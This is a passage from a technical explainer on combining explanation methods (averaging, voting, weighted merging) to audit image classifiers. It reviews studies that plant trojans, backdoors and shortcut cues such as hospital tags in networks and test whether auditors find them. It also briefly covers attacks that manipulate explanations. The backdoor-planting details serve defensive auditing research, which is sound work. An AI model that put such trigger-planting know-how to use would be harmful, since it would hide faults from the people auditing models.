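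The choice of reviews probably made this response more likely. The two models disagreed on only 10% of the test reviews, but participants saw a contradiction every time. No group saw the second model's prediction without its explanation, so people may have become more sceptical because another model disagreed, and the highlighted words may have added nothing.

The group closest to an audit of one model saw words for and against the prediction, and it relied on wrong predictions more than the group that saw a second model. LIME produced both sets of words, so this group did not see a conflict between two methods. Participants also judged single reviews, and nobody asked them whether the classifier had a fault. An auditor might still use a second model by training another bone-age network on films without tags and looking at the hands on which the two networks disagree. She could then compare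 predictions as well as explanations, and a tagged film that only the original network classes as pre-pubertal would be a stronger lead than any difference between two heatmaps.

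## Merging several attributions into one

If explanation methods still disagree after an auditor has matched their settings, she can merge their attributions into a single map to read and compare across films. Whether the merged map describes the network better than the originals depends on the merging rule and on how the methods' errors are related.

### Scale

Suppose three methods score four patches of a hand radiograph. The numbers are invented, and the last three rows merge them in different ways.

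| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Method B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Method C | 5 | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean of the raw scores | 2.13 | **13.47** | 1.07 | 0.67 |
| Mean of the normalized scores | **0.50** | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Borda points | **8** | 7 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The raw mean ranks patch 2 first, although two of the three methods rank patch 1 higher, because C's numbers are much larger than the others. This difference in size may be meaningless, since a gradient is 255 times larger if the program stores brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255.

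*Normalizing* here means dividing each method's scores by their sum, which turns C's into 0.10, 0.80, 0.06 and 0.04. Patch 1 then has the highest mean. *Borda voting* uses only the order of the patches. Under each method, the first patch gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last none, and tied patches share their points. Patch 1 also has the highest Borda total.

The two rules can give different results. If A's first two scores were 0.55 and 0.45, the normalized mean would switch to patch 2, by 0.52 to 0.38, but the Borda points would stay the same. In the normalized mean, C's large margin for patch 2 outweighs A's small margin for patch 1. That makes sense only if the size of a normalized score means the same thing for every method.

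Dividing scores by their sum can also inflate them when some are negative. For example, 0.5 and −0.4 sum to 0.1, so they become 5 and −4. Researchers often avoid this by taking absolute values or discarding negative scores before merging, but then the auditor can't tell from the merged map whether the hospital tag counts for or against the pre-puberty class.

### What averaging removes

Write each method's score for a patch as the true score plus two errors. One is a systematic error $b$ that all the methods share. The other averages zero, has variance $s^2$ for every method, and has correlation $r$ between any two methods. The mean of $M$ methods keeps $b$ unchanged. The variance of the other error is a sum of $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, divided by $M^2$:

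$$\frac{1}{M^2}\big[M s^2 + M(M-1)\,r s^2\big]=s^2\Big(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\Big).$$

With five independent methods ($r=0$), the variance falls to 0.2$s^2$. With $r=0.6$, it falls only to 0.68$s^2$, which reduces the typical error (the square root of the variance) by about 18%. Five more methods with the same correlation would lower the variance to 0.64$s^2$, and it would stay above 0.6$s^2$ however many were added. If every method fills removed patches with black and so gives a black mark a score of zero, the merged score is zero too.

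An auditor can't determine $r$ from the agreement between her maps, because the methods can agree whether they are right or wrong.

The formula also assumes that the methods are equally accurate. If two independent methods have error variances of 1 and 9, their mean has a variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, which is worse than using the first method alone. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would lower the variance to 0.9, but an analyst has to know which method is better to choose them.

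Averaging also requires that all the methods estimate the same true score, and methods that measure different things do not. In the earlier example, $f=3x_1+x_2$, the gradient gives 3 and 1, and removal methods give 0.3 and 2. Normalized, these become 0.75 and 0.25 for the gradient and 0.13 and 0.87 for removal. Their mean is 0.44 and 0.56, which describes neither the effect of a small change nor the effect of removal. An average of methods from the same cluster is easier to interpret, but those methods are also the most likely to share errors.

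### AGG-Mean and AGG-Var

*Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019) proposed two simple rules that later studies use as baselines. *AGG-Mean* normalizes each method's attribution map to sum to one and averages the maps. *AGG-Var* then divides this average at each pixel by $\sigma+\epsilon$, which reduces the importance of pixels on which the methods disagree. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the methods' scores for that pixel, and $\epsilon$ is a constant that prevents division by very small numbers.

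Their argument for averaging is an identity. If $E^*$ is the true explanation, $E_j$ the map from method $j$ and $\bar E$ the mean map, then

$$\frac1M\sum_j\|E_j-E^*\|^2=\|\bar E-E^*\|^2+\frac1M\sum_j\|E_j-\bar E\|^2.$$

The last term can't be negative, so the mean map's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members, but it can easily be larger than the best member's. If the true score is 0.5 and two methods give 0.7 and 0.9, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. The mean score of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.09.

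The identity holds for any $E^*$, including a false explanation. If most of the methods only trace edges, the mean map is also closer to an edge drawing than the typical individual map is.

Still, a guarantee that the merged attribution will beat the average of the methods it combines is useful to an auditor who doesn't know which method suits her network. Rieger and Hansen tested five ImageNet classifiers by replacing parts of each image with an uninformative filler, starting with the parts that a method scored highest, and measuring how quickly the output fell. The best single method was Grad-CAM for three networks, guided backpropagation for one and SmoothGrad for one. AGG-Mean, which merged these three with the gradient and integrated gradients, beat the best single method on four networks by 0.5 to 3.3 points, on a scale where most methods scored between 73 and 86. On the fifth, ResNet50,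 it tied with guided backpropagation at 80.9, although Rieger and Hansen report that it did best on all five. On small images of handwritten digits, merging improved little or not at all on the best single method.

AGG-Var scored at most 0.5 points higher than AGG-Mean. The gap is probably small partly because of the constant $\epsilon$, which the researchers set to ten times the average $\sigma$ after trying multiples of 1, 10 and 100. The divisor is then 11 times the average $\sigma$ for a pixel with average disagreement and 12 times for a pixel with twice as much, so disagreement hardly affects the map. The researchers do not report what measure they used to choose $\epsilon$, so it may have been tuned to the test. AGG-Mean has no such constant to tune.

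Rieger and Hansen also tested the maps against deliberate manipulation. An attacker made tiny changes to an image so that its explanation would resemble that of another image while the output stayed nearly the same. The attack raised the correlation between the explanation and its target by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods, and by 0.54 for an average of the gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP, even though the attacker knew how the average was computed. This attacker could alter only the image, whereas a company that wants to hide a fault from an auditor also controls the network's weights. Rieger and Hansen mention earlier work in which attacks on the weights carried over to all the explanation methods considered.

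### Weights tuned for each image

One can test each attribution map against the model and give more weight to those that do well, instead of treating all methods equally. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, do this separately for each image.

For faithfulness, they hide a random 20% of the image by blurring it and record how far the output falls. A faithful map should have predicted that fall, so the scores of the hidden pixels should add up to it. They repeat this $m$ times and choose the weights $w_j$ that minimize

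$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(\sum_j w_j P_{jk}-\Delta_k\Big)^2,\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1,$$

where $P_{jk}$ is the fall that method $j$ predicts in trial $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is the actual fall. The measure is called *infidelity*, and lower values are better.

An invented example has just two trials. Hiding the tag lowers the output by 0.6, and hiding the finger joints lowers it by 0.2.

| | Tag | Joints | Sum of squared errors |
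|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fall | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Method 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Method 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Equal weights | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.025 |
| Best weights (0.6 and 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

Merging helps a lot here because one method overestimates the tag and the other underestimates it. If both had given the tag 0.9, the merged value would have been 0.9 whatever the weights. Decker and colleagues warn that a weakness common to all the methods may survive merging, and they recommend using a diverse set.

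The word "provably" in their title applies only to the measure being minimized. All the weight can go to one method, so the best weights can't do worse on that measure than the best single method. In practice the weights come from a limited number of trials, and the researchers prove that the possible shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$.

For 500 ImageNet images per network, they used 50 trials to choose the weights and 200 new ones to judge the result. This guards against fitting the weights to particular trials, but both steps used the same measure. On ResNet18, the weighted map had an infidelity of 2.595, compared with 2.916 for the best single method, and it also had lower infidelity on the other four networks. The plain average had higher infidelity than the best single method on all five, though on ResNet18 the difference was small (2.928 against 2.916). It was still lower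 than the individual methods' average of 3.19, as expected from the identity.

The weights tuned for infidelity also did well when the researchers filled the hidden areas with black or the image's average colour. They did less well on a test that removes the highest-scored pixels, where a larger fall in the model's confidence is better. Removing the top 10% lowered ResNet18's confidence by 2.66 with these weights, by 3.09 with guided backpropagation alone, and by 3.36 with weights tuned only for stability, the best result. Infidelity and the removal test are both supposed to measure faithfulness, so an auditor who tunes a merged map to one can't assume it will do well on the other.

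Tuning for stability alone is risky for a different reason: the program would give all the weight to a map that stays the same whatever the model does. Among real methods, guided backpropagation was the most stable on three of the five networks in the stability tests, and its maps hardly changed in the 2018 randomization tests. Decker and colleagues recommend minimizing infidelity and instability together, which makes this failure less likely.

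Adding methods beyond the third barely helped. Infidelity fell from 2.69 with two methods to 2.46 with three, then only to 2.43 with seven. The variance formula predicts this levelling off for correlated methods, but the researchers added the methods in a fixed order, so the improvement at three may have come from the third method, guided backpropagation, rather than from the number of methods. In another test, infidelity was 2.82 with three gradient methods, 2.92 with three methods that remove or replace parts of the image, and 2.76 with all six. Diversity may have helped, but the combined set also had twice as many methods.

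The same procedure can merge several versions of one method. Decker and colleagues ran LIME with six combinations of patch shape and *sparsity*, a setting that limits how many patches receive a score. When the object in the photograph was small, the tuning gave more weight to the sparser versions. Merging could therefore help an auditor who doesn't know she is looking for something small, such as a hospital tag, and so can't choose the sparsity in advance.

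The weight of a single method often varied from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across images. Two films can therefore have different merged maps partly because the program mixed the methods differently, so an auditor who compares films should look at the weights too. Minimizing both measures took about 8 seconds per image on ResNet18, so 500 films would take a little over an hour.

### Sign conflicts and outvoted methods

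Averaging signed scores can erase a feature that every method considers important. If three methods give it $v$, $v$ and $-2v$, the mean is zero. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, give this example and avoid the problem by merging ranks based on absolute scores. For each feature they compute

$$\frac{\sum_l w_l r_l}{\sum_l w_l}\,(1+0.15\,n),$$

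where $r_l$ is the feature's position in method $l$'s ranking, $w_l$ is a weight and $n$ is the number of methods that dissent on the sign. A low result means an important feature. If the three methods rank the feature second, second and first and have equal weights, its average position is 1.67, and the penalty for one dissenter raises this to 1.92. The feature stays near the top.

The actual weights depend on the scores. Within one method, a feature's weight is proportional to $1/\sqrt{|a|}$, where $a$ is its score, so a score of 0.01 gets ten times the weight of a score of 1. Vascotto and colleagues do this to push negligible features down the ranking. But suppose two methods score a feature 1 and rank it first, and a third, with scores of similar average size and spread, gives it 0.01 and ranks it tenth. A plain average of the ranks puts the feature at position 4, and the weighted average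 puts it at 8.5. The one method that misses the feature outweighs the two that find it, whereas an audit should favour the two.

One study merged DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP on eight tabular data sets. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. The study measured stability by making small, realistic changes to each data point and computing the rank correlation between the old and new explanations. The merged explanation's stability lay between that of its most and least stable members. The study lists it as a general property that a merged explanation is never more stable than its most stable member.

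An average can sometimes be more stable than all of its members. In the image experiments by Decker and colleagues, the plain average on MobileNetV2 had an instability of 0.586, compared with 0.747 for the most stable of its seven members. The variance formula allows an average to be either more or less stable than its best member, since averaging removes much of the noise when the members are about equally noisy and largely independent. The choice of stability measure may also matter. A rank correlation ignores the size of the scores, whereas a squared distance can shrink simply because averaging has flattened the map.

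To validate their stability scores, Vascotto and colleagues checked whether data points with stable explanations were also those on which three separately trained networks made the same prediction. The rank-based rule did better than the plain average on four data sets and worse on three. The networks never disagreed on the eighth, so the check could not be applied there. The check doesn't test the sign penalty's effect on any known fault, and it can't show whether the merged explanation is faithful to one network.

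A follow-up paper, *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), averages explanations of three different models: a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On all five data sets, the stability of the merged explanation again fell between those of the individual explanations. On the white wine data it was 66.7%, compared with 66.6% for the least stable of the three. Such an average may be informative about the data, but it doesn't explain the one model that an auditor has to judge.

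*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) handles conflicts by weighting each method in proportion to its average agreement with the others. Suppose the gradient and SmoothGrad agree with each other at 0.9 and with KernelSHAP at 0.3. The averages are then 0.6 for the gradient, 0.6 for SmoothGrad and 0.3 for KernelSHAP, so KernelSHAP's share of the total weight falls from a third to a fifth because the other two methods are nearly the same. On the income model, a rule like this could have suppressed SHAP, the only tool that gave a useful signal.

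Pirie and colleagues used the merged importances as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour classifier and measured how well it predicted. With explanations of single predictions, AGREE matched or beat a simple average of ranks on seven of eight data sets. With explanations of the whole model, it brought no clear gain. Importances score well on this test if they give large weights to features that help predict the data, whether or not the audited model relies on those features. A hospital tag predicts the class very well, so giving it a large weight would improve the score even if the network ignored the tag.

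### Ten methods and five merging rules

The most direct comparison of merging rules on images comes from Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, which they presented at a conference in April 2026. They explained ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 classifiers on ImageNet and three medical collections, BloodMNIST, DermaMNIST and BreastMNIST. Their ten methods were:

- the gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation and its relative deconvolution, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, and two approximations of Shapley values called GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP, all of which pass information backwards through the network;
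- occlusion and feature ablation, which remove parts of the input.

They averaged each map's scores within squares of 14 × 14 pixels, ranked the squares, and merged the rankings. Besides simple averaging and Borda voting, they tried *reciprocal rank fusion* (RRF), in which a square at position $p$ earns $1/(c+p)$ points for some constant $c$. The *Kemeny–Young* rule selects the ranking that reverses the fewest pairs of squares across the methods' rankings. The *Schulze* rule compares squares two at a time by majority vote and uses chains of majorities to resolve cycles, in which majorities rank square A above B, B above C, and C above A.

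Voting rules of this kind have theoretical guarantees only under certain assumptions. One is that the rankings are independent. Another is that the probability of a ranking $\pi$ falls exponentially with its distance $d$ from the true ranking $\pi^*$:

$$P(\pi\mid\pi^*)\propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi,\pi^*)}.$$

Xu and colleagues ran each voting rule twice, once with all ten methods and once with a filtered set. The filtered set contained the "top-n" explanations, where $n$ was the smallest number for which the distances passed a statistical test of the exponential pattern.

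They judged the result by masking the 20 highest-ranked squares with the data set's average colour. The table below gives their ResNet-18 scores on two data sets. Lower scores are better, and each arrow points from the score for all ten methods to the score for the filtered set.

| Rule | ImageNet, fidelity | ImageNet, consistency | DermaMNIST, fidelity | DermaMNIST, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
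| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda | 0.35 → 0.31 | 0.43 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| RRF | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.45 → 0.37 | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.54 |
| Schulze | 0.39 → 0.31 | 0.47 → 0.37 | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.55 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.58 → 0.57 |

The paper defines fidelity as the loss of accuracy after masking and consistency as the share of predictions that change, but marks lower values as better. So the figures are presumably the accuracy that remains and the share of predictions that stay the same.

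On ImageNet, no rule for merging all ten methods without a filter beat the best single method. With the filter, every voting rule beat it on fidelity, by 0.02 to 0.04, but the single method was still better on consistency, at 0.34 compared with 0.37 to 0.43 (lower is better). On DermaMNIST, the filtered votes were better on both measures. The conclusion that filtered voting consistently improves on the best explanation is therefore too strong for ImageNet. It is also too strong for stability, because when the researchers added salt-and-pepper noise to the DermaMNIST images, fidelity degraded by 0.066 to 0.099 for the filtered votes and by only 0.033 for the best single method.

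The researchers don't explain how they ranked the explanations to find the top $n$. If they ranked them by fidelity on the test images, they selected explanations using the same measure they later used to evaluate the result. They also don't report a simple average of the filtered set, so one can't tell whether the voting rules helped or whether dropping the poor methods would have been enough.

Because nobody knows the true ranking, Xu and colleagues tested for the exponential pattern using distances from the merged ranking. Methods that all trace edges could pass this test if their rankings scattered around an edge map in that pattern. The test can show that the explanations resemble noisy copies of some common ranking, but not that this ranking describes the network.

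They also conclude that a lack of independence does little harm. They split the data into separate parts, trained a model on each, explained the models with different methods and merged the explanations. The results, which the paper doesn't print, were not meaningfully different from those for models trained on the same data. This experiment varies how independent the models are, but an auditor runs several methods on one model and needs to know whether those methods share errors (the $r$ and $b$ of the variance formula). Eight of the ten methods pass information backwards through the network, so occlusion and feature ablation could not outweigh an error the other eight shared.

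### A tag that only one method detects

These six studies measured stability, the effect of hiding pixels, or how well a second classifier predicted. None of them planted a fault in a model and checked whether the merged explanation revealed it. A merged map can score well on all of these measures and still be worse for an audit than one of the maps it combines.

Suppose the tag's effect on the bone-age network has levelled off, so that four gradient methods give it a score of zero and KernelSHAP gives it 0.50. All five give the finger joints 0.15. The mean is 0.10 for the tag and 0.15 for the joints, so the tag ranks second despite having the highest score in any of the maps. AGG-Var lowers the tag's score further because the methods disagree about it, and AGREE reduces the weight of KernelSHAP. Weights tuned for infidelity could move the tag back to first place, because hiding it lowers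 the output and only KernelSHAP's scores predict that drop, but the random trials would have to hide the tag often enough for the drop to affect the weights.

The auditor could also keep the highest score that any method gives a patch. The tag would then stay at 0.50 and rank first, but patches that a single method highlights by mistake would also keep their high scores. This rule makes sense if checking a lead takes little work, such as covering a patch and running the network again. If she prefers the mean, she should keep the separate maps alongside it. The mean is 0.10 both when all five methods give 0.10 and when one gives 0.50 and the rest give 0, but only the second pattern suggests a cue that most of her methods can't detect.

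## Whether combined methods find more planted faults

To learn whether combining explanation methods helps an auditor, researchers have to plant faults in a model, give some people single methods and others the combination, and count how many faults each group finds. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of this kind on image classifiers.

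### Twelve trojans in one network

A *trojan* is a fault that someone trains into a network so that a particular *trigger* in the input produces a wrong output. Casper and colleagues planted 12 of them in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

- Four *patch* trojans respond to a small picture pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji, for instance, makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- Four *style* trojans respond when a program redraws the whole photograph in a certain texture. Elephant skin produces "ice cream".
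- Four *natural feature* trojans respond to an object that happens to be in the scene. A fork produces "cicada".

To plant the trojans, the researchers altered or relabelled about 1 in 3,000 training images for each patch or style and 1 in 1,500 for each natural feature. The patch and style trojans worked on 82 to 100% of new images that contained the trigger, but the natural feature trojans worked on only 31 to 43%. Half of the patch and style trojans work only on photographs of a single class. For example, a green star makes the model classify a wallet as an orangutan but doesn't affect how it classifies other objects. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

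Ordinary test images rarely contain a trigger, so an auditor in this position is like one who has never seen a tagged radiograph. Casper and colleagues warn that real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, because planting a trojan usually creates a very strong link between the trigger and the output.

### Sixteen attribution methods and an edge detector

The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on images that all contained the trigger, an advantage that this auditor lacks. They used the four patch trojans, 100 photographs and two networks (the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19). They scored each attribution map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. They scored an edge detector, which ignores the network, in the same way.

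Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling beat it modestly on average. KernelSHAP is not among them, although it estimates the same values as Shapley value sampling, so the software's default settings may have mattered as much as the choice of method.

The mask is a strict standard. A patch covers about 8% of the image. If the network recognizes a patch by only half of it, a perfectly faithful map would mark only that half and correlate with the mask at about 0.69. An edge detector could score higher on a patch full of fine detail. The experiment therefore shows that most of these maps outline a trigger poorly, but it is weaker evidence that they would fail to draw an auditor's attention to the trigger.

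Casper and colleagues did not merge the 16 maps. They also caution against relying on occlusion alone, because it is known to perform poorly on small features, large features and sets of features.

### Nine synthesis methods and 1,000 people

For the main experiment, the researchers assumed that the auditor has no image with a trigger. They used nine methods that generate or search for suspicious pictures:

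- four versions of feature visualization, applied either to the output for the target class or to neurons inside the network;
- TABOR and adversarial patches, which search for a pattern that pushes other photographs into the target class when pasted into them;
- two *robust feature-level adversary* methods, which run the same search through an image-generating network so that the patches look more like objects;
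- SNAFUE, which starts from such generated patches and looks through 265,457 natural images for those that the network processes similarly.

They recruited 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw ten pictures per trojan from a different method, and the tenth group saw the pictures from all nine. For every trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

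On average, no single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time. The best single methods were SNAFUE, the two robust feature-level adversary methods, and one version of feature visualization. TABOR and the two versions of feature visualization that used a Fourier representation of the image showed no convincing success. The group that saw the output of every method had the highest average, but its lead was not statistically significant. None of the methods was generally successful with style trojans.

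A small benefit from combining methods could have gone unnoticed. With 100 people per group, the standard error for one method on one trojan is up to 5 percentage points, so two groups may have to differ by about 14 points on that trojan before the difference is clear. Averaging over trojans reduces the noise from participants, but there were only 12 trojans, and Casper and colleagues found it hard to predict which methods would work on which trojans.

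The tenth group also saw more pictures, up to 90 per trojan instead of ten, so any advantage could come from the number of pictures rather than the variety of methods. A fairer comparison would include another group that saw 90 pictures from the best single method. The researchers already had enough pictures for this, since they generated 100 with each method and kept the ten that best met that method's objective.

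All nine methods produce pictures of possible triggers. No group saw a synthetic picture next to a heatmap or a LIME weight, so the experiment can't show whether feature visualization, SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP would work well together on the bone-age network. People who saw all nine sets of pictures did about as well as people who saw only the best set, even though they had to work out for themselves which ones to trust. An auditor who doesn't know in advance which synthesis method suits her network therefore probably loses little accuracy by looking at all of them.

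Her task would still be much harder than the participants'. The methods were given the target class, and most also used the source class when a trojan had one. She would have to search every class, and the methods would generate pictures even for classes without a trojan. Each survey question had a correct trigger among its options, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people would see a trigger in the pictures when none existed.

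### The follow-up competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun et al., 2024) describes a contest on the same network. Entrants had to beat the earlier benchmark's best method, with which people chose the right answer from eight options 49% of the time. If people who didn't recognize a trigger guessed evenly among the options, about 42% recognized it. RFLA-Gen2, a modified robust feature-level adversary method, set a new record. Across the two studies, methods have helped people identify every patch and natural feature trojan, but the style trojans remain hard to identify.

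The competition did not test combinations of entries. But contestants also had to guess the triggers of four secret trojans, and their guesses show whether they made the same mistakes.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Found | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Found | Found | Found | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Found | Basket | Found | Found |
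| TextCAVs | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Found | Found | Found | Found |

A majority vote among the five entries would have identified all four triggers, because no two entries gave the same wrong answer. TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2 each identified all four alone, so the vote would have matched the best entries but not beaten them. Voting would still help someone who didn't know which entries were best. Four trojans are too few to estimate how often a vote would match the best entries.

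Unlike the other methods, TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2 also used a clean network for comparison. TextCAVs, for example, looked for concepts that the trojaned network was sensitive to and an ordinary ImageNet network was not. This comparison may have helped more than any combination of pictures would have, but the auditor of the bone-age network has no clean version of it.

The Prototype Generation entry, a form of feature visualization, illustrates why such a comparison is useful. Its developers found that maximizing a class output tended to show the class's ordinary features and obscure the trojan. Likewise, a visualization of the pre-puberty output might show mostly growth plates even if the network relies heavily on the tag.

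FEUD instead combines methods by running them in sequence. It first synthesizes a likely trigger. A model trained on images and text then describes the trigger in words, and an image generator redraws it from that description. FEUD's pictures are the most realistic in the competition. But the later steps depend on the first, so if the synthesized trigger is wrong, the generator may only make the wrong object easier to recognize.

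In the earlier benchmark, the advantage of combining methods was not significant. Casper and colleagues cite that benchmark in their discussion of the competition when they write that ensembles of methods tend to do better than any individual method, but it does not support so general a claim.

### Known and unknown signals in radiographs

Adebayo and colleagues tested their methods one at a time, so they have no direct result on combinations. Their measurements do help to show what a combination could achieve. Besides the hospital tag, they planted a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and they used knee radiographs and dog photographs as well as hands. They compared attribution maps using three measures:

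- *Known-signal detection* is the similarity between the faulty network's map of an image with the signal and an ideal map that marks only the signal. High values are good.
- *Cause for concern* is the similarity between the faulty and the normal network's maps of an image without the signal. Despite the name, high values are bad, because the auditor sees nothing unusual.
- *False alarm* is the similarity between the two networks' maps of an image with the signal. High values are bad here too, because the map looks much the same whether or not the network relies on the signal. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

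The results for the tag on the bone-age task were as follows.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first and last rows matter most to an auditor who has found a tagged film. The maps' similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 to 0.81 when the network relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 when it did not. That is a small difference for someone who sees only one network's map. For the gradient on dog photographs, similarity was lower for the faulty network (0.71) than for the normal one (0.76). Averaging these four maps would not remove the problem, since all four mark the tag on a network that ignores it.

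The methods failed in a different way on the blurred background. Even when the researchers knew about the blur, the maps on the bone-age task had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.21 to the ideal map, so combining these methods would provide very little useful information.

TCAV, which tests concepts that the user supplies, seems to complement the attribution maps. When the researchers supplied the tag and the stripes as concepts, TCAV detected the faulty network's reliance on them and did not falsely report the same reliance in the normal network. A heatmap could therefore reveal the tag and TCAV could test whether the network relies on it, but somebody would still have to notice the tag and collect examples. Adebayo and colleagues examined a way to automate this work, which cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a candidate concept. The program isolated the tag in only 25% of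 the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### What single-method results imply for a combination

Suppose the auditor follows up a lead whenever at least one method raises it. If two methods catch shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the faults, the share she catches is at least the larger of the two and at most their sum:

$$\max(p_1,p_2)\;\le\;p_{\text{either}}\;\le\;\min(1,\;p_1+p_2).$$

The same limits apply to false alarms. If no method gives a usable warning when the signal is unknown, this rule catches nothing either.

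She might do better by adding the methods' scores together, even if each score is only weakly informative. Suppose a method scores a randomly chosen faulty network higher than a randomly chosen normal one 60% of the time, where 50% would be chance. If the scores follow normal distributions, adding the scores of two equally good and independent methods raises this to 64%, and adding five raises it to 71%. Methods computed from the same gradients are not independent, so combining four gradient maps would help less. Adebayo and colleagues' results don't rule out a modest improvement, but they give little reason to expect a reliable detector.

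Their study with 200 people raises the same question about human judgment. These are the median ratings, from 1 to 5, that participants gave the dog-breed classifiers, including the models without planted faults.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
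| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A helpful explanation should lower the faulty model's rating more than the sound model's. SmoothGrad and TCAV were each associated with a median rating one point lower for the faulty model, with or without a warning. A ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction made no difference. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so these patterns are only suggestive. No condition showed SmoothGrad and TCAV together, so the study did not test whether combining them would lower ratings enough for people to reject the faulty model.

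### Two methods that miss different faults

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, also tested methods separately, but they used enough faulty models to show which methods fail on the same ones. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed, and collected 24 anomalous ones. For each explanation $z$ of an anomalous network, they calculated

$$A=\frac{\text{average distance from } z \text{ to the normal networks' explanations}}{\text{average distance between the normal networks' explanations}}.$$

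They averaged $A$ over 50 images and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every normal network. Each of the five methods detected at least nine of the ten networks with stark anomalies, such as training on very noisy images. Such anomalies usually lower test accuracy, so an auditor can usually notice them without explanations.

The other 14 networks had subtler faults. Six had backdoors, trojans triggered by altered pixels. Four were trained on images with the class number printed in a corner, a cue much like the hospital tag. One was trained on photographs with blurred faces, and three were trained without any images of a certain class. The table converts the published detection rates into numbers of networks. A *caricature* is a feature visualization that starts from a particular image and exaggerates what a layer responds to in it.

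| Method | Backdoors (of 6) | Printed class number (of 4) | Blurred faces (of 1) | Missing class (of 3) | Total (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Denain and Steinhardt did not combine the methods, but we can work out from these counts what a pair would have caught. Together, caricatures and integrated gradients detected 10 of the 14 networks, three more than the best single method. Adding the other three methods would not have caught any more. Integrated gradients missed 9 of the 14 networks overall (64%) and 4 of the 7 that caricatures missed (57%), so the two methods' failures were close to independent. The pair also has the mix an auditor would hope for, with one feature visualization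 method and one attribution method.

Combining methods also raises the chance of a false alarm, which the study did not measure. If a thirteenth normal network were equally likely to take any place in the ranking, one method would score it highest, and so raise a false alarm, with probability 1/13, or about 8%. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 15% with two independent methods and 33% with five. The pair also looks best partly because it was chosen after seeing the results, although it still catches nine or ten of the 14 with the two other distance measures that Denain and Steinhardt tried.

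Integrated gradients depend heavily on having images that contain the trigger. On ordinary photographs, they flagged only one of the six backdoored networks. When Denain and Steinhardt mixed in photographs that contained the trigger, integrated gradients gave those photographs the higher anomaly score 94 to 99% of the time. Caricatures flagged all six backdoored networks from ordinary photographs, but in most layers they barely distinguished images with the trigger from images without it. An auditor could use caricatures to decide whether a network needs a closer look and integrated gradients to pick out the images with the trigger, if she has any.

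Neither method helped with the missing classes. But each of those networks had zero accuracy on the class it had never seen, so a table of accuracy by class would have exposed the fault. Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy, with 12 nearly identical normal networks for comparison.

### Multiplying LIME and SHAP to expose hidden bias

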